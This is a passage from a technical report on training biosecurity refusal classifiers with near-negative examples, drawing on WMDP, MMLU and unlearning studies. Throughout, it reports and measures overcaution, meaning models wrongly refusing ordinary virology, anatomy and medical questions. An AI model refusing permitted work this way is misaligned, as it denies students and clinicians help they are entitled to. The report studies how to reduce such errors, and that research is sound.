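| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

In Zephyr, college biology scores hardly changed, while virology, the subject closest to the hazardous material, fell to about the level of guessing. The overall MMLU score fell by 1.5 points, so someone who looked only at that score might have concluded that the method was precise. The damage was much narrower than in NAVER's refusal baseline, so distant harmless data do not always put a whole subject at risk, but here they failed to protect virology.

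Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as their harmless text, which had little to do with biology. They had first built a biology retain set from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords to exclude the topics that WMDP-Bio covers. They dropped this set because CUT worked better when the harmless text was clearly different from the hazardous text. With similar text, they explain, the model could relearn what it was supposed to forget.

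They acknowledge that using Wikitext as the retain set prevents CUT from selecting exactly which knowledge to keep, and they encourage others to try the biology set. But that set's keyword filter removed papers on the topics nearest to the hazardous ones, so it might have protected virology less than general biology, which was already fairly well preserved.

The spread also happens outside biology. When Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn law, its accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics barely affected accuracy on mathematics, which went from 34.6% to 33.5%. Some neighbouring subjects evidently overlap more with the unlearned subject than others do.

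However, a model can lose accuracy without refusing. In NAVER's open-ended tests, the models that had undergone unlearning refused none of the virology questions but got most of them wrong. This may be worse for a student than a refusal, because the student has no warning that a safeguard caused the wrong answer.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) tried the biology retain set together with its cybersecurity counterpart. They used a variant of RMU, another unlearning method from Li and colleagues, and kept the settings they had used with Wikitext. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, the method lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 63.7% to 62.6%. With Wikitext, it had lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a closely related model, from 67.3% to 26.3% at the same layer. At the few layers where the method did cause substantial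 forgetting with the biology retain set, overall MMLU accuracy also collapsed.

Dang and colleagues attribute this to text shared between the biology forget and retain sets. In samples of 1,000 documents from each set, the average overlap score was 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words. Their explanation is plausible, but the settings were chosen for Wikitext and may have been wrong for the new data. They also report only overall MMLU accuracy, so we can't tell whether the biology text protected performance on virology. In a refusal classifier, overlap between harmful and benign examples would show up as lower recall.

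*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), a more recent paper on unlearning, measures how far each retained item is from the forget set in the model's activations and confirms that the closest items degrade most. To counter this, it samples those items more often in training, much like hard-negative mining.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, found damage that an ordinary test would miss. One model trained with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. A similar model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered with gibberish when the same question followed a preface about a biosecurity review. A classifier could fail in the same way on a harmless request if pathogens have already come up in the conversation.

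Ling and colleagues reduced the damage without collecting harmless text closer to the hazardous material. Their method moves the activations for hazardous text toward nearby activations from harmless text, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. With their method, accuracy after a WMDP question was 43.0%, and ordinary MMLU accuracy was almost the same as under RMU. As with Token Inoculation, changing what the model learned to do with hazardous material made it more useful on harmless material.

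### Changing only the harmless examples

None of these studies isolates the effect of near negatives on refusal. NAVER's comparison holds the harmless examples fixed, and CUT's published results use only Wikitext. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that varies only the near negatives in biology refusal training.

The closest available evidence concerns harmful requests in general. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse the same harmful requests but varied the harmless ones. One harmless set was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, the general collection that Wang and colleagues also used. The other had only 248 examples, which GPT-4o made by removing the harm from the harmful training requests and keeping everything else. One example is a question about how to get documents from an office filing cabinet legally.

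They also had GPT-4o rewrite the matched examples to be less similar to the originals by dropping either one detail or any number of details. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 whose original safety training had been weakened. The ordinary requests come from Koala, a collection of chat prompts, and the harmful ones from SorryBench.

| Harmless training examples | Ordinary requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
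|---|---|---|
| None (before refusal training) | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Matched examples, up to one detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Matched examples, any number of details dropped | 60.3% | 4.2% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more wrongful refusals than a general set almost 90 times as large. Closeness seems to have mattered a great deal, since the advantage nearly disappeared when the rewrites dropped a single detail. But the model trained on the matched examples also let more harmful requests through, and it still refused ordinary requests about four times as often as before training.

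The comparison with Alpaca probably exaggerates the benefit of matched examples. The model trained on Alpaca also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, even though it had seen thousands of examples of ordinary requests being answered, so something else may have pushed that training too far toward refusal. A second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, is more convincing because neither version refused any maths problems. The model refused 67% of harmless requests designed to mirror harmful ones when trained with Alpaca, compared with 18% when trained with the matched examples. However, the matched examples reduced safety more than in the first experiment, raising the share of SorryBench requests that the model answered from 8% to 25%.

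Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases such as apologies, so the percentages are approximate. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to biology, where harmful and harmless versions of a request may be harder for a model to distinguish than they are when the request is about a filing cabinet.

In one training mixture, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes all 1,400 harmless examples that resemble harmful requests. An experiment in biology could use a similar design, but it would be better to replace the near negatives with the same number of distant ones, to keep the training set the same size. The positives would also have to stay the same, and the test would need to report both refusals of virology questions and recall on hazardous ones. Each version would need many more than three runs, because NAVER's baseline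 varied so much across three.

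## What WMDP and MMLU questions can and cannot stand for

An experiment on near negatives needs questions labelled by whether a model should refuse them. WMDP-Bio and MMLU are the easiest sources of questions, but researchers wrote both benchmarks to measure what language models know, and neither has refusal labels. A developer who uses WMDP-Bio as the positives and MMLU as the negatives assumes those labels, and the assumption is much more accurate for some questions than for others.

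### How experts chose the WMDP-Bio questions

Academics and technical consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the WMDP questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues put the cost at more than $200,000, or over $54 for each question in the final version. By comparison, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid $0.65 for an edited film review.

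The final version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in WMDP-Bio, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Early copies of the paper give a total of 4,157, with 1,520 in WMDP-Bio. According to the project's notes, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the team removed some biology questions in April 2024 for "insufficient dual-use potential". A classifier trained with an early copy of the dataset as positives would therefore learn to refuse some questions that the team later judged too benign to include.

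| WMDP-Bio category | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | 240 | 228 |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | 281 | 233 |
| Viral vector research | 345 | 228 |
| Expanding access to pathogens | 152 | 135 |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism, plus reverse genetics | 502 | 449 |
| Total | 1,520 | 1,273 |

Of the 247 questions removed, 117 were about viral vectors, the viruses researchers use to carry genes into cells. Much of gene therapy depends on these vectors, so it is not surprising that some of the questions had little potential for harm. The notes don't give reasons for each category, however.

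The categories come from a threat model, an account of how an attacker might make a weapon. Here, the attacker starts with an idea, then designs, builds and tests an agent, learning from each round until the agent is ready for release. Li and colleagues focused on agents that could cause a pandemic because they think advances in bioengineering have increased that risk the most. They covered each stage only as far as outside biosecurity experts thought safe and added nothing on releasing potential pandemic pathogens.

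"The WMDP Benchmark" sorts biological knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general biology, which a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. The middle level is expert knowledge close to the hazard, such as reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses in a laboratory. The highest level is knowledge of how to make a weapon.

WMDP-Bio tests the middle level. A public set of questions from the top level would help attackers, so Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. The team immediately dropped any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then judged whether each remaining biology and chemistry question was sensitive, and lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export controls.

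Experts removed the most sensitive WMDP-Bio questions before publication, and the team later removed some of the least hazardous ones.

### What a classifier learns from these positives

WMDP-Bio does not include the requests that are most important to block. A classifier trained on it learns to recognise the middle level of hazard, and its developer has to hope that it will score the top level at least as high.

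When Li and colleagues used WMDP to guide unlearning, the model also lost knowledge tested by a private set of more sensitive biology questions. Knowledge of the two kinds of questions therefore seems to be connected inside a language model, and a classifier that detects hazard in WMDP questions might also detect it in the more sensitive ones.

But the worst requests probably also look different. A WMDP question asks for one fact and offers four possible answers, whereas someone trying to make a weapon might ask for a plan, or for help with an experiment that keeps failing, and might spread the request over a long conversation. This difference matters more for a classifier than for unlearning, because a classifier has to recognise the request itself, while unlearning acts on knowledge that is much the same however a person asks for it. High recall on held-out WMDP-Bio questions is evidence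 about the middle level only. To test the top level, a developer needs a private test set written by biosecurity experts.

The positive label also implies more danger than the benchmark's makers claim. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes what WMDP-Bio tests as "biothreat-related yet harmless knowledge". Its questions and answers are public because experts judged that publishing them would add little risk. Li and colleagues also note that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps a weapon requires. A "refuse" label on a WMDP-Bio question therefore means that the answer is close to something dangerous, and a classifier that learns this label perfectly will still refuse many questions whose answers would do no harm.

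Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vectors have significant benefits for medicine, but believe that giving the general public access to this knowledge would have little value and could be actively harmful. A company whose customers are hospitals might reasonably disagree. 18% of the WMDP-Bio questions depend on this judgement. Li and colleagues would give approved users, such as virology researchers, a model without the restriction, so a developer who copies their labels but offers no such exemption adopts a stricter policy than theirs.

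WMDP and MMLU also leave a gap in defensive knowledge. Li and colleagues mainly chose offensive knowledge for WMDP, because a model that had unlearned biosafety protocols would be less useful to people doing beneficial work. That choice makes sense for unlearning, but it means the positives contain little about biosafety, and MMLU has no biosafety subject to supply negatives. A technician's question about how to disinfect a laboratory after a spill shares much of its vocabulary with the positives, and the training data contains few similar questions labeled as benign.

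### Questions that models can answer without reading them

WMDP-Bio also has a weakness as a test of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They needed a reliable test to check whether language models trained from scratch on data from which they had removed biothreat material lacked that knowledge.

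Given only the four answer options, without the question, three language models chose the correct answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right, or 31.8% of the benchmark. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 180 questions, so the models were probably relying on many of the same cues.

Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the three models, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. But some of the 405 questions may test knowledge. When only one of four statements about a virus is true, a model can use knowledge of the virus to pick out the true one without seeing the question.

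O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. The difference shows up clearly in their own models:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Even the models trained on filtered data answered about half of the guessable questions correctly, so their scores on the full benchmark overstate their knowledge of biothreats.

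A model that knew nothing about the subject but could still choose plausible answers might score about 40% on a multiple-choice test, as these filtered models did. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after unlearning with RMU, which suggests that RMU also damaged its ability to choose plausible answers. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

A guessable question is just as useful as a positive example for a refusal classifier, because how easy the options are doesn't affect whether a model should answer it. But a developer who uses WMDP-Bio accuracy to measure what the guarded model knows should use the 868 questions. And if the classifier reads the answer options as well as the question, it could learn the habits of the people who wrote them, which is one reason to choose the format of the training data carefully.

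### MMLU, subject by subject

Almost all of MMLU's 57 subjects are clearly harmless, but they differ greatly in what a classifier can learn from them about biology. The table lists the main groups, roughly in order of distance from WMDP-Bio.

| MMLU subjects | What they can teach as negatives | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Pathogens can appear in harmless questions | Most research-level laboratory work |
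| Medical genetics | So can genes and mutations | Engineering of organisms |
| School and college biology | Biology is not dangerous in itself | Research-level material |
| Anatomy, clinical knowledge and medicine | Expert language about disease can be harmless | Laboratory methods |
| School and college chemistry | So can chemicals and reactions | Pathogens |
| History, law, philosophy and other humanities | Ordinary prose, including talk of war, can be harmless | Almost all biology |
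| Mathematics | Symbols and calculations can be harmless | Almost everything in the positives |

School and college biology questions are the obvious near negatives, and adding them should weaken the rule "refuse biology". But WMDP-Bio consists of expert questions, and MMLU's ordinary biology stops at college level. In the three-feature example, a classifier with school biology among its negatives learned to refuse advanced biology instead. MMLU's professional medicine questions are advanced, but they are about treating patients. A classifier trained with them as negatives could similarly learn to answer clinical questions while still refusing anything from a research laboratory.

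O'Brien and colleagues had better negatives for this purpose. They trained the classifier in their data filter on 198,184 documents, including papers on general biology and papers close to the hazard. Both kinds are advanced biology papers, so the classifier can't separate them well by subject or academic level.

The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter shows how hard it is to tell such documents apart by vocabulary. It flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the papers close to the hazard, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology papers. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "viral evolution" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells.

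On labelled documents from WMDP's collections, O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98% of those close to the hazard, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were close to the hazard. Together with the reported accuracy of 69%, these figures imply that it flagged just over half of the harmless documents. Word counts were nearly enough in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used mostly distant negatives. The methods are too different to compare directly, and O'Brien and colleagues designed their list to miss as little as possible. But word counts would probably do much worse if the negatives were harmless papers from the same field as the hazard.

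MMLU's answer key also contains some errors, and the virology scores look suspicious. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 93.9% of the college biology questions correctly but only 58.2% of the virology questions. Two of the three open models they tested, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, had gaps of more than 30 points. Virology may just be harder, but errors in the key would produce the same gap.

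These errors matter little for training a refusal classifier. If the key to an anatomy question gives B when the correct answer is C, the question is still harmless, and the error doesn't affect a classifier that is given only the question. The error does matter if the developer also trains the guarded model to give the keyed answer, which would teach it something false. It also matters if the developer uses MMLU accuracy to measure how much damage a safeguard has done, because a faulty key makes the measurement noisier.

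A wrong harmlessness label does more damage than a wrong answer key, because the classifier learns to predict the harmlessness label. Such mistakes are also most likely among near negatives, where labels are hardest to judge and each example has the most influence on the boundary. A developer with a limited budget for expert review should therefore spend it on checking whether the near negatives are harmless, and can leave most of the answer keys unchecked.

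### The dispute over virology

Virology is the MMLU subject that researchers disagree about. Li and colleagues describe MMLU's questions as introductory virology, which they think a model should keep, and count the loss of accuracy on them as a fault in their method. *Mark, Don't Erase*, a paper from NAVER, also treats the questions as harmless and counts refusals of them as mistakes.

O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, used school and college biology to measure the harmless biology that a model should retain. They left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap significantly with the topics in WMDP-Bio, and they also left both out of their test of unrelated knowledge. In effect, they expected a filter aimed at WMDP-Bio to remove some virology and did not count that against it. Their finding that filtering had little effect on other abilities therefore does not cover virology.

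Labeling the questions as negatives or positives can reverse the meaning of a result. After ordinary refusal training, NAVER's model refused 58% of the virology questions. If those questions are negatives, 58% is the false-positive rate and should be lower, but if they are positives, it is the recall and should be higher.

The case for labelling MMLU's virology questions as negatives is that most of them test things a medical student has to know. They are also the most useful negatives in MMLU. WMDP-Bio has its own virology category of 228 questions, so adding MMLU virology to the negatives puts questions about viruses under both labels, and the classifier has to learn some other difference between them. The risk is lower recall, because the two kinds of question overlapped in the activations of NAVER's model, and a classifier that cannot separate them may give both lower scores.

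The reason to label these questions as positives is caution. A developer who believes that answering a harmful request could contribute to a pandemic may accept many wrongful refusals to avoid doing so, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. But a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat viruses as a reason to refuse. Testing it on a set with the same labels won't reveal the problem, because refusing a medical student's question will count as a success.

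Leaving virology out of the negatives avoids disputes over labels, but the positives still contain plenty of it and the negatives now contain almost none, so the subject again becomes a shortcut for deciding what to refuse. Leaving it out of a test set also removes the questions most likely to reveal this problem.

"Negative" seems the better default label for a classifier meant to let ordinary biology through, but each question should get its own label rather than one based on its subject. The set that NAVER used has only 166 virology questions, so a virologist could probably read them all in a day or two and relabel the few that a given policy would refuse. Reports should also separate virology results from other biology results, so that readers who disagree with the labels can interpret them differently.

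### When a high score did not carry over to real documents

Even with the labels settled, a classifier that separates answers to WMDP questions from answers to MMLU questions may do badly on other text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found this at Anthropic when they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from language models' training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They needed a classifier to recognise harmful documents but had no labelled documents to test it on.

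Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the harmless documents by answering MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which does not refuse, generated the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The harmless documents were therefore closer to the harmful ones than answers to a random sample of MMLU questions would have been.

Chen and colleagues compared the classifiers by their F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful:

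F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written policy on these weapons, scored 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over the entire training corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model instead and tested whether adding the prompted Sonnet as a second step would improve the filter.

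To test each filter, the researchers trained one model from scratch on filtered data and another on the same amount of unfiltered data, then compared their accuracy on WMDP. Filtering with the small classifier alone, at the threshold they chose, lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities.

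Adding the higher-scoring classifier made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, meaning that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

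Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits how the researchers made their test. A real training corpus contains patents, forum arguments, lecture notes and badly scanned papers, and few of these read like a chatbot's answer to an exam question. The harmful and harmless synthetic documents may also have differed in ways unrelated to harm. The MMLU questions were generally easier than the WMDP questions, so the academic level of an answer could have helped separate the two sets. The harmless answers also came from a different version of the model than the harmful ones, so small differences in style might have helped too.

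The failure is less certain than it seems from the two F1 scores. The successful filter changed accuracy by only 2.9 points, so a slight increase with the other filter could be largely noise. Both models in the main comparison also scored well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. At that level, WMDP accuracy is a rather weak measure of what a model knows. Still, the second step clearly did not bring the improvement expected from its F1 score.

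A refusal classifier faces a similar shift when it moves from exam questions to real conversations, and the proportion of harmful examples also changes. Suppose a classifier has a precision and recall of 0.96 on a test set that is half harmful, so it wrongly flags 4% of the harmless examples. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, its precision falls to about 0.002 and its F1 score to about 0.005, even though its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests hasn't changed.

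Chen and colleagues did read a sample of the real documents that their classifiers had flagged, and found that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but finding what a classifier misses requires reading documents that it let through, preferably those that scored just below the threshold.

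## Building the training set step by step

The synthetic documents that misled Chen and colleagues differed from real ones in ways unrelated to harm. A refusal classifier's training set can have the same fault. It is much easier to prevent this while collecting the data than to find it afterwards. Each step below depends on the ones before it. For example, nobody can check a label without a rule for assigning it.

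### Step 1: Write the labelling rule

Building the training set starts with a rule for which requests the classifier should refuse, written in enough detail that two specialists would usually give the same request the same label. Developers often skip this step, so the datasets they use determine what the classifier refuses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its openly released safety classifier, describes how the company finalized a written policy with 2,940 subcategories before producing any examples. For each harmful topic, the policy also lists the legitimate uses that the classifier should allow.

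Weidener and colleagues offer a compact rule for biology. They wrote 15 prompts that a model should clearly refuse, each of which had to meet five criteria:

- The target is high-risk, such as a tightly regulated organism.
- The request has an explicit harmful aim.
- It asks for a procedure or something else the user could act on.
- It mentions no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.
- It is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse it.

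These criteria suit a small test set whose labels nobody should dispute, but they are too narrow for training. Under the fourth criterion, any dangerous request that mentioned a vaccine would be labeled a negative. A training rule must also specify which information the classifier should withhold regardless of the user's stated purpose.

The right rule depends on who will use the product. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts 542 prompts into three sets: 249 on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on dual-use research, and 144 that a model should always answer. The researchers think a public chatbot should refuse the first two sets, but they would let verified scientists ask about dual-use research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, similarly concludes that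 no single pattern of refusals is correct for every product. Two developers can therefore be right to give the same question opposite labels, and each should check a dataset's labels against its own rule before adopting them.

### Step 2: Take the positives

WMDP-Bio is the obvious source of positives, but most of its questions ask for a fact, so few would meet Weidener and colleagues' requirement that a request ask for something the user can act on. A developer can accept a smaller set of positives or write a broader rule that includes knowledge close to the hazard, which WMDP was designed to cover. Even though positives are scarce, including questions that the rule would permit teaches the classifier to refuse legitimate requests, and their labels will conflict with those of the near negatives.

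Besides public questions, the training set needs requests like those that real users send, which biosecurity specialists should write and keep private. Marshall and colleagues' requests range from single sentences to several paragraphs and from casual to academic, and some deliberately name no organism, so that a model cannot succeed just by recognising pathogens. A classifier trained on positives this varied has fewer shortcuts to learn.

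### Step 3: Collect the negatives in tiers

Each tier of negatives corrects a different false rule:

| Tier | False rule it corrects |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Refuse anything unfamiliar |
| School biology | Refuse biology |
| Expert but harmless biology | Refuse advanced biology |
| Harmless questions that sound alarming | Refuse words such as "kill" or "toxin" |

The usual mistake is to fill the set with general-knowledge questions, the easiest tier to collect, and to judge its quality by the total number of negatives.

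Public benchmarks supply the expert biology tier least well. A developer can supplement MMLU's virology questions with biology questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, but Marshall and colleagues count only about 105 of them. This tier should include ordinary medical science. Okonkwo and colleagues found that the exam questions Claude Fable 5 refused were on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, which medical students are tested on every year. In another set of questions, the cases it refused most were standard presentations of inherited metabolic diseases. A developer can include such questions, labelled as harmless, in a new classifier's training set.

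Alarming but harmless questions are easier to find. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five public collections of them: 250 prompts from XSTest, 300 from OKTest, 379 from CoCoNot, 1,319 from OR-Bench and 3,269 from PHTest. None of these collections is specifically about biology, so a developer will probably have to write questions such as "Which bacteria in raw chicken can kill you?"

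### Step 4: Match the form of the two classes

If all the positives come from one collection and all the negatives from another, anything that identifies the collection also predicts the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, reports that a simple classifier using features from a language model's activations identified which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

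Exam questions in both classes therefore need to be rewritten as natural requests by the same method. The developer can remove the answer options and have one language model rewrite every question under the same instructions. Someone should then check a sample of the rewritten positives, because the model may make a hazardous question harmless while it is still labeled for refusal.

HaloGuard modelled its synthetic prompts on real ones so that both classes had realistic length and tone. It also corrected for length, because language models tended to write prompts about one length category longer than requested.

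Even a carefully written set can have mismatched classes. Marshall and colleagues' harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the ones a model should refuse, because many are deliberately high-level questions about risky topics. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but a classifier trained on those prompts could learn to refuse long, practical requests. Before training, a developer can try to predict the labels from length alone, then from the number of technical terms alone. If either works much better than chance, the classes still need matching.

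### Step 5: Remove duplicates and check disputed labels

A near duplicate of a question already in the training set adds little, and if the two are split between the training and test data, the test score will be too high. For *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built a training set about political persuasion and rejected new prompts whose similarity to an existing one exceeded about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had not finished checking for near duplicates between their training and test prompts, so their results may be somewhat optimistic.

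This kind of filter can damage a set that contains near negatives. A hazardous request and its harmless counterpart may differ by only one word, and a filter that ignores labels would delete one of them. It is better to remove duplicates separately within each class. A specialist should review any two very similar requests with opposite labels, because they are either a valuable pair or a labelling mistake.

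Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write their prompts, reviewed each prompt three times and kept only those that everyone approved. Few developers could afford this for a whole training set, but a language model can help find the labels that most need review. *Protect* (2025), a paper on safety classifiers for businesses, describes a "teacher" model whose labels differed from the original ones in about 21% of cases. Most of its corrections were to harmless items originally labeled as failures.

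A model should not make the final decision on how to label biology questions, since it may itself tend to refuse harmless ones. If specialists still disagree about a request after discussing it, the developer should leave it out of training.

### Step 6: Set the proportions and class weights

HaloGuard's 1,259,451 examples are 35.0% harmful, 47.9% harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17.2% ordinary harmless requests. This mixture is a reasonable starting point, though the best one for biology could be quite different. Copying the proportions of real traffic would be a mistake because if one request in 10,000 is hazardous, a set of 10,000 examples would contain only one hazardous request.

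When one class is larger, developers often weight the examples so that both classes have equal influence:

weight of each example in a class = N / (2 × n)

where N is the number of examples in the whole set and n is the number in that class.

Weighting the training examples changes how readily a classifier refuses, but gives it no new information about which questions are dangerous. If its scores behave like probabilities, multiplying the weight of every positive example by k multiplies the odds it gives that a question is dangerous by k. Developers can get much the same effect by moving the threshold after training.

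Weights can also make a small tier count for more. A developer might triple the weight of each virology question so that thousands of other negatives do not outweigh the tier. Any mislabelled virology question then also counts three times as much, so specialists should check the labels first.

### Step 7: Hold out whole subjects

A random split puts questions on the same topic into both the training and test data. A classifier can then do well by recognising topics it has already seen, as the probes in Wang and colleagues' study may have done. Holding out a whole subject shows whether the classifier can judge danger in unfamiliar material. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses a similar test that leaves out one collection of prompts at a time. Some features that had been good at separating malicious from harmless prompts stopped working on the collection left out of training.

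When the developer holds out a subject for testing, they should remove its examples from both classes in the training set, so that the classifier does not learn to predict the label from the subject. A hazardous request and its harmless counterpart should also go together into either the training set or the test set, because a classifier trained on one has already seen most of the other.

MMLU questions that a developer has used as negatives can no longer serve as an independent test, even if they are rewritten as natural requests. A low refusal rate on them shows only that the classifier has learned its training examples. Unused questions from the same MMLU subjects are a little better, but they still share a source and a style with the training data. Developers who want to report results on MMLU have to reserve some of its subjects before training and should also test on questions from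 other sources, such as BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is building a classifier for a public chatbot, has a rule broad enough to cover WMDP-Bio, and decides to hold out genetics. The developer reserves MMLU's 100 medical genetics questions as harmless examples and WMDP-Bio's 228 questions on viral vectors as the closest hazardous match. This leaves 1,045 WMDP-Bio questions as positives for training. The table shows a possible training set, with MMLU counts taken from its test questions.

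| Group | Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | WMDP-Bio without viral vectors | 1,045 | 27.4% |
| General knowledge | Sample of MMLU outside biology, medicine and chemistry | 700 | 18.3% |
| School biology | MMLU high-school biology (310) and college biology (144) | 454 | 11.9% |
| Expert harmless biology | MMLU virology (166) and GPQA biology (about 105) | 271 | 7.1% |
| Alarming but harmless | OKTest | 300 | 7.9% |
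| Harmless counterparts | Written by specialists, one for each positive | 1,045 | 27.4% |
| **Total** | | **3,815** | **100%** |

With the benchmarks alone, the set would have 1,045 hazardous expert biology questions and only 271 harmless ones, so a classifier that refused all expert biology questions would be right on about 79% of them. Adding the harmless counterparts lowers that to 44%. The counterparts would be expensive, at roughly $56,000 if each cost as much as a WMDP question (about $54).

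The training set has 2,770 negatives, so giving the two classes equal total weight requires a weight of about 1.83 for each positive and 0.69 for each negative, a ratio of 2.65. A request that would score 0.50 without these weights would score about 0.73 with them.

After training, the developer measures recall on the 228 viral vector questions and the false-positive rate on the 100 genetics questions. With only 100 questions, the false-positive rate is a rough estimate. If the classifier refuses five of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The developer could repeat the test with a different subject held out each time, which takes little compute when the classifier is a probe.

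For simplicity, the example leaves the genetics questions among the 454 school biology questions in training, but a strict test would remove them too. A developer whose rule allows research on viral vectors could not treat those 228 questions as positives and would need to hold out another category.

### When the benchmarks run out

One way to get more near negatives is to write a harmless counterpart for each positive, as in the worked example. HaloGuard's policy makes this systematic by listing the legitimate requests most likely to be confused with each harmful one. For arson, these include questions from fire investigators, who also use words such as "accelerant". Across seven general safety benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts, but these averages are weak evidence of how well it handles biology prompts.

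*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of pairs without retraining a classifier. Each entry in the system's memory describes when to block a certain kind of request and which similar requests to allow. The system gives the relevant entries to a language model, which then blocks or allows the request. On AgentHarm, an AI agent benchmark with 176 harmful test prompts and 176 harmless counterparts, the system refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks, while earlier systems refused 28% to 85%. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the systems.

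The other way is hard-negative mining, or collecting harmless requests that the current classifier blocks. The blocked requests still need labels. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier blocked 95 hazardous requests along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer who labelled every blocked request as a negative would be right 99% of the time, but the next version would be trained to allow all 95 hazardous requests.

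Developers of search systems have a similar problem, because the hardest "irrelevant" documents in their training data are often relevant ones that nobody labelled. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, and *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling such documents, describe several remedies, including filtering out negatives that look too much like positives. In biology, those may also be the most useful near negatives, so a specialist should review them before anyone discards them.

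Mining harmless requests also does not find the hazardous ones that a classifier misses, and correcting those misses requires new positive examples. According to *BioSecBench-Refusal*, refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a model may refuse a harmless task that contains flagged terms and overlook a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

### Three recent methods

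Three methods published in 2026 use harmless lookalikes in different ways. All three train the language model itself to refuse instead of training a separate classifier, and none has separate results for biology.

**Contrastive refinement.** Lu and colleagues observed that when a model learns to refuse a prompt x, it also becomes more likely to refuse a similar prompt x′. The increase is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's weights during training. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming, and that ordinary safety training barely changed it.

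The method adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 alarming but harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones to train the model to separate the two groups in its activations at a middle layer. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

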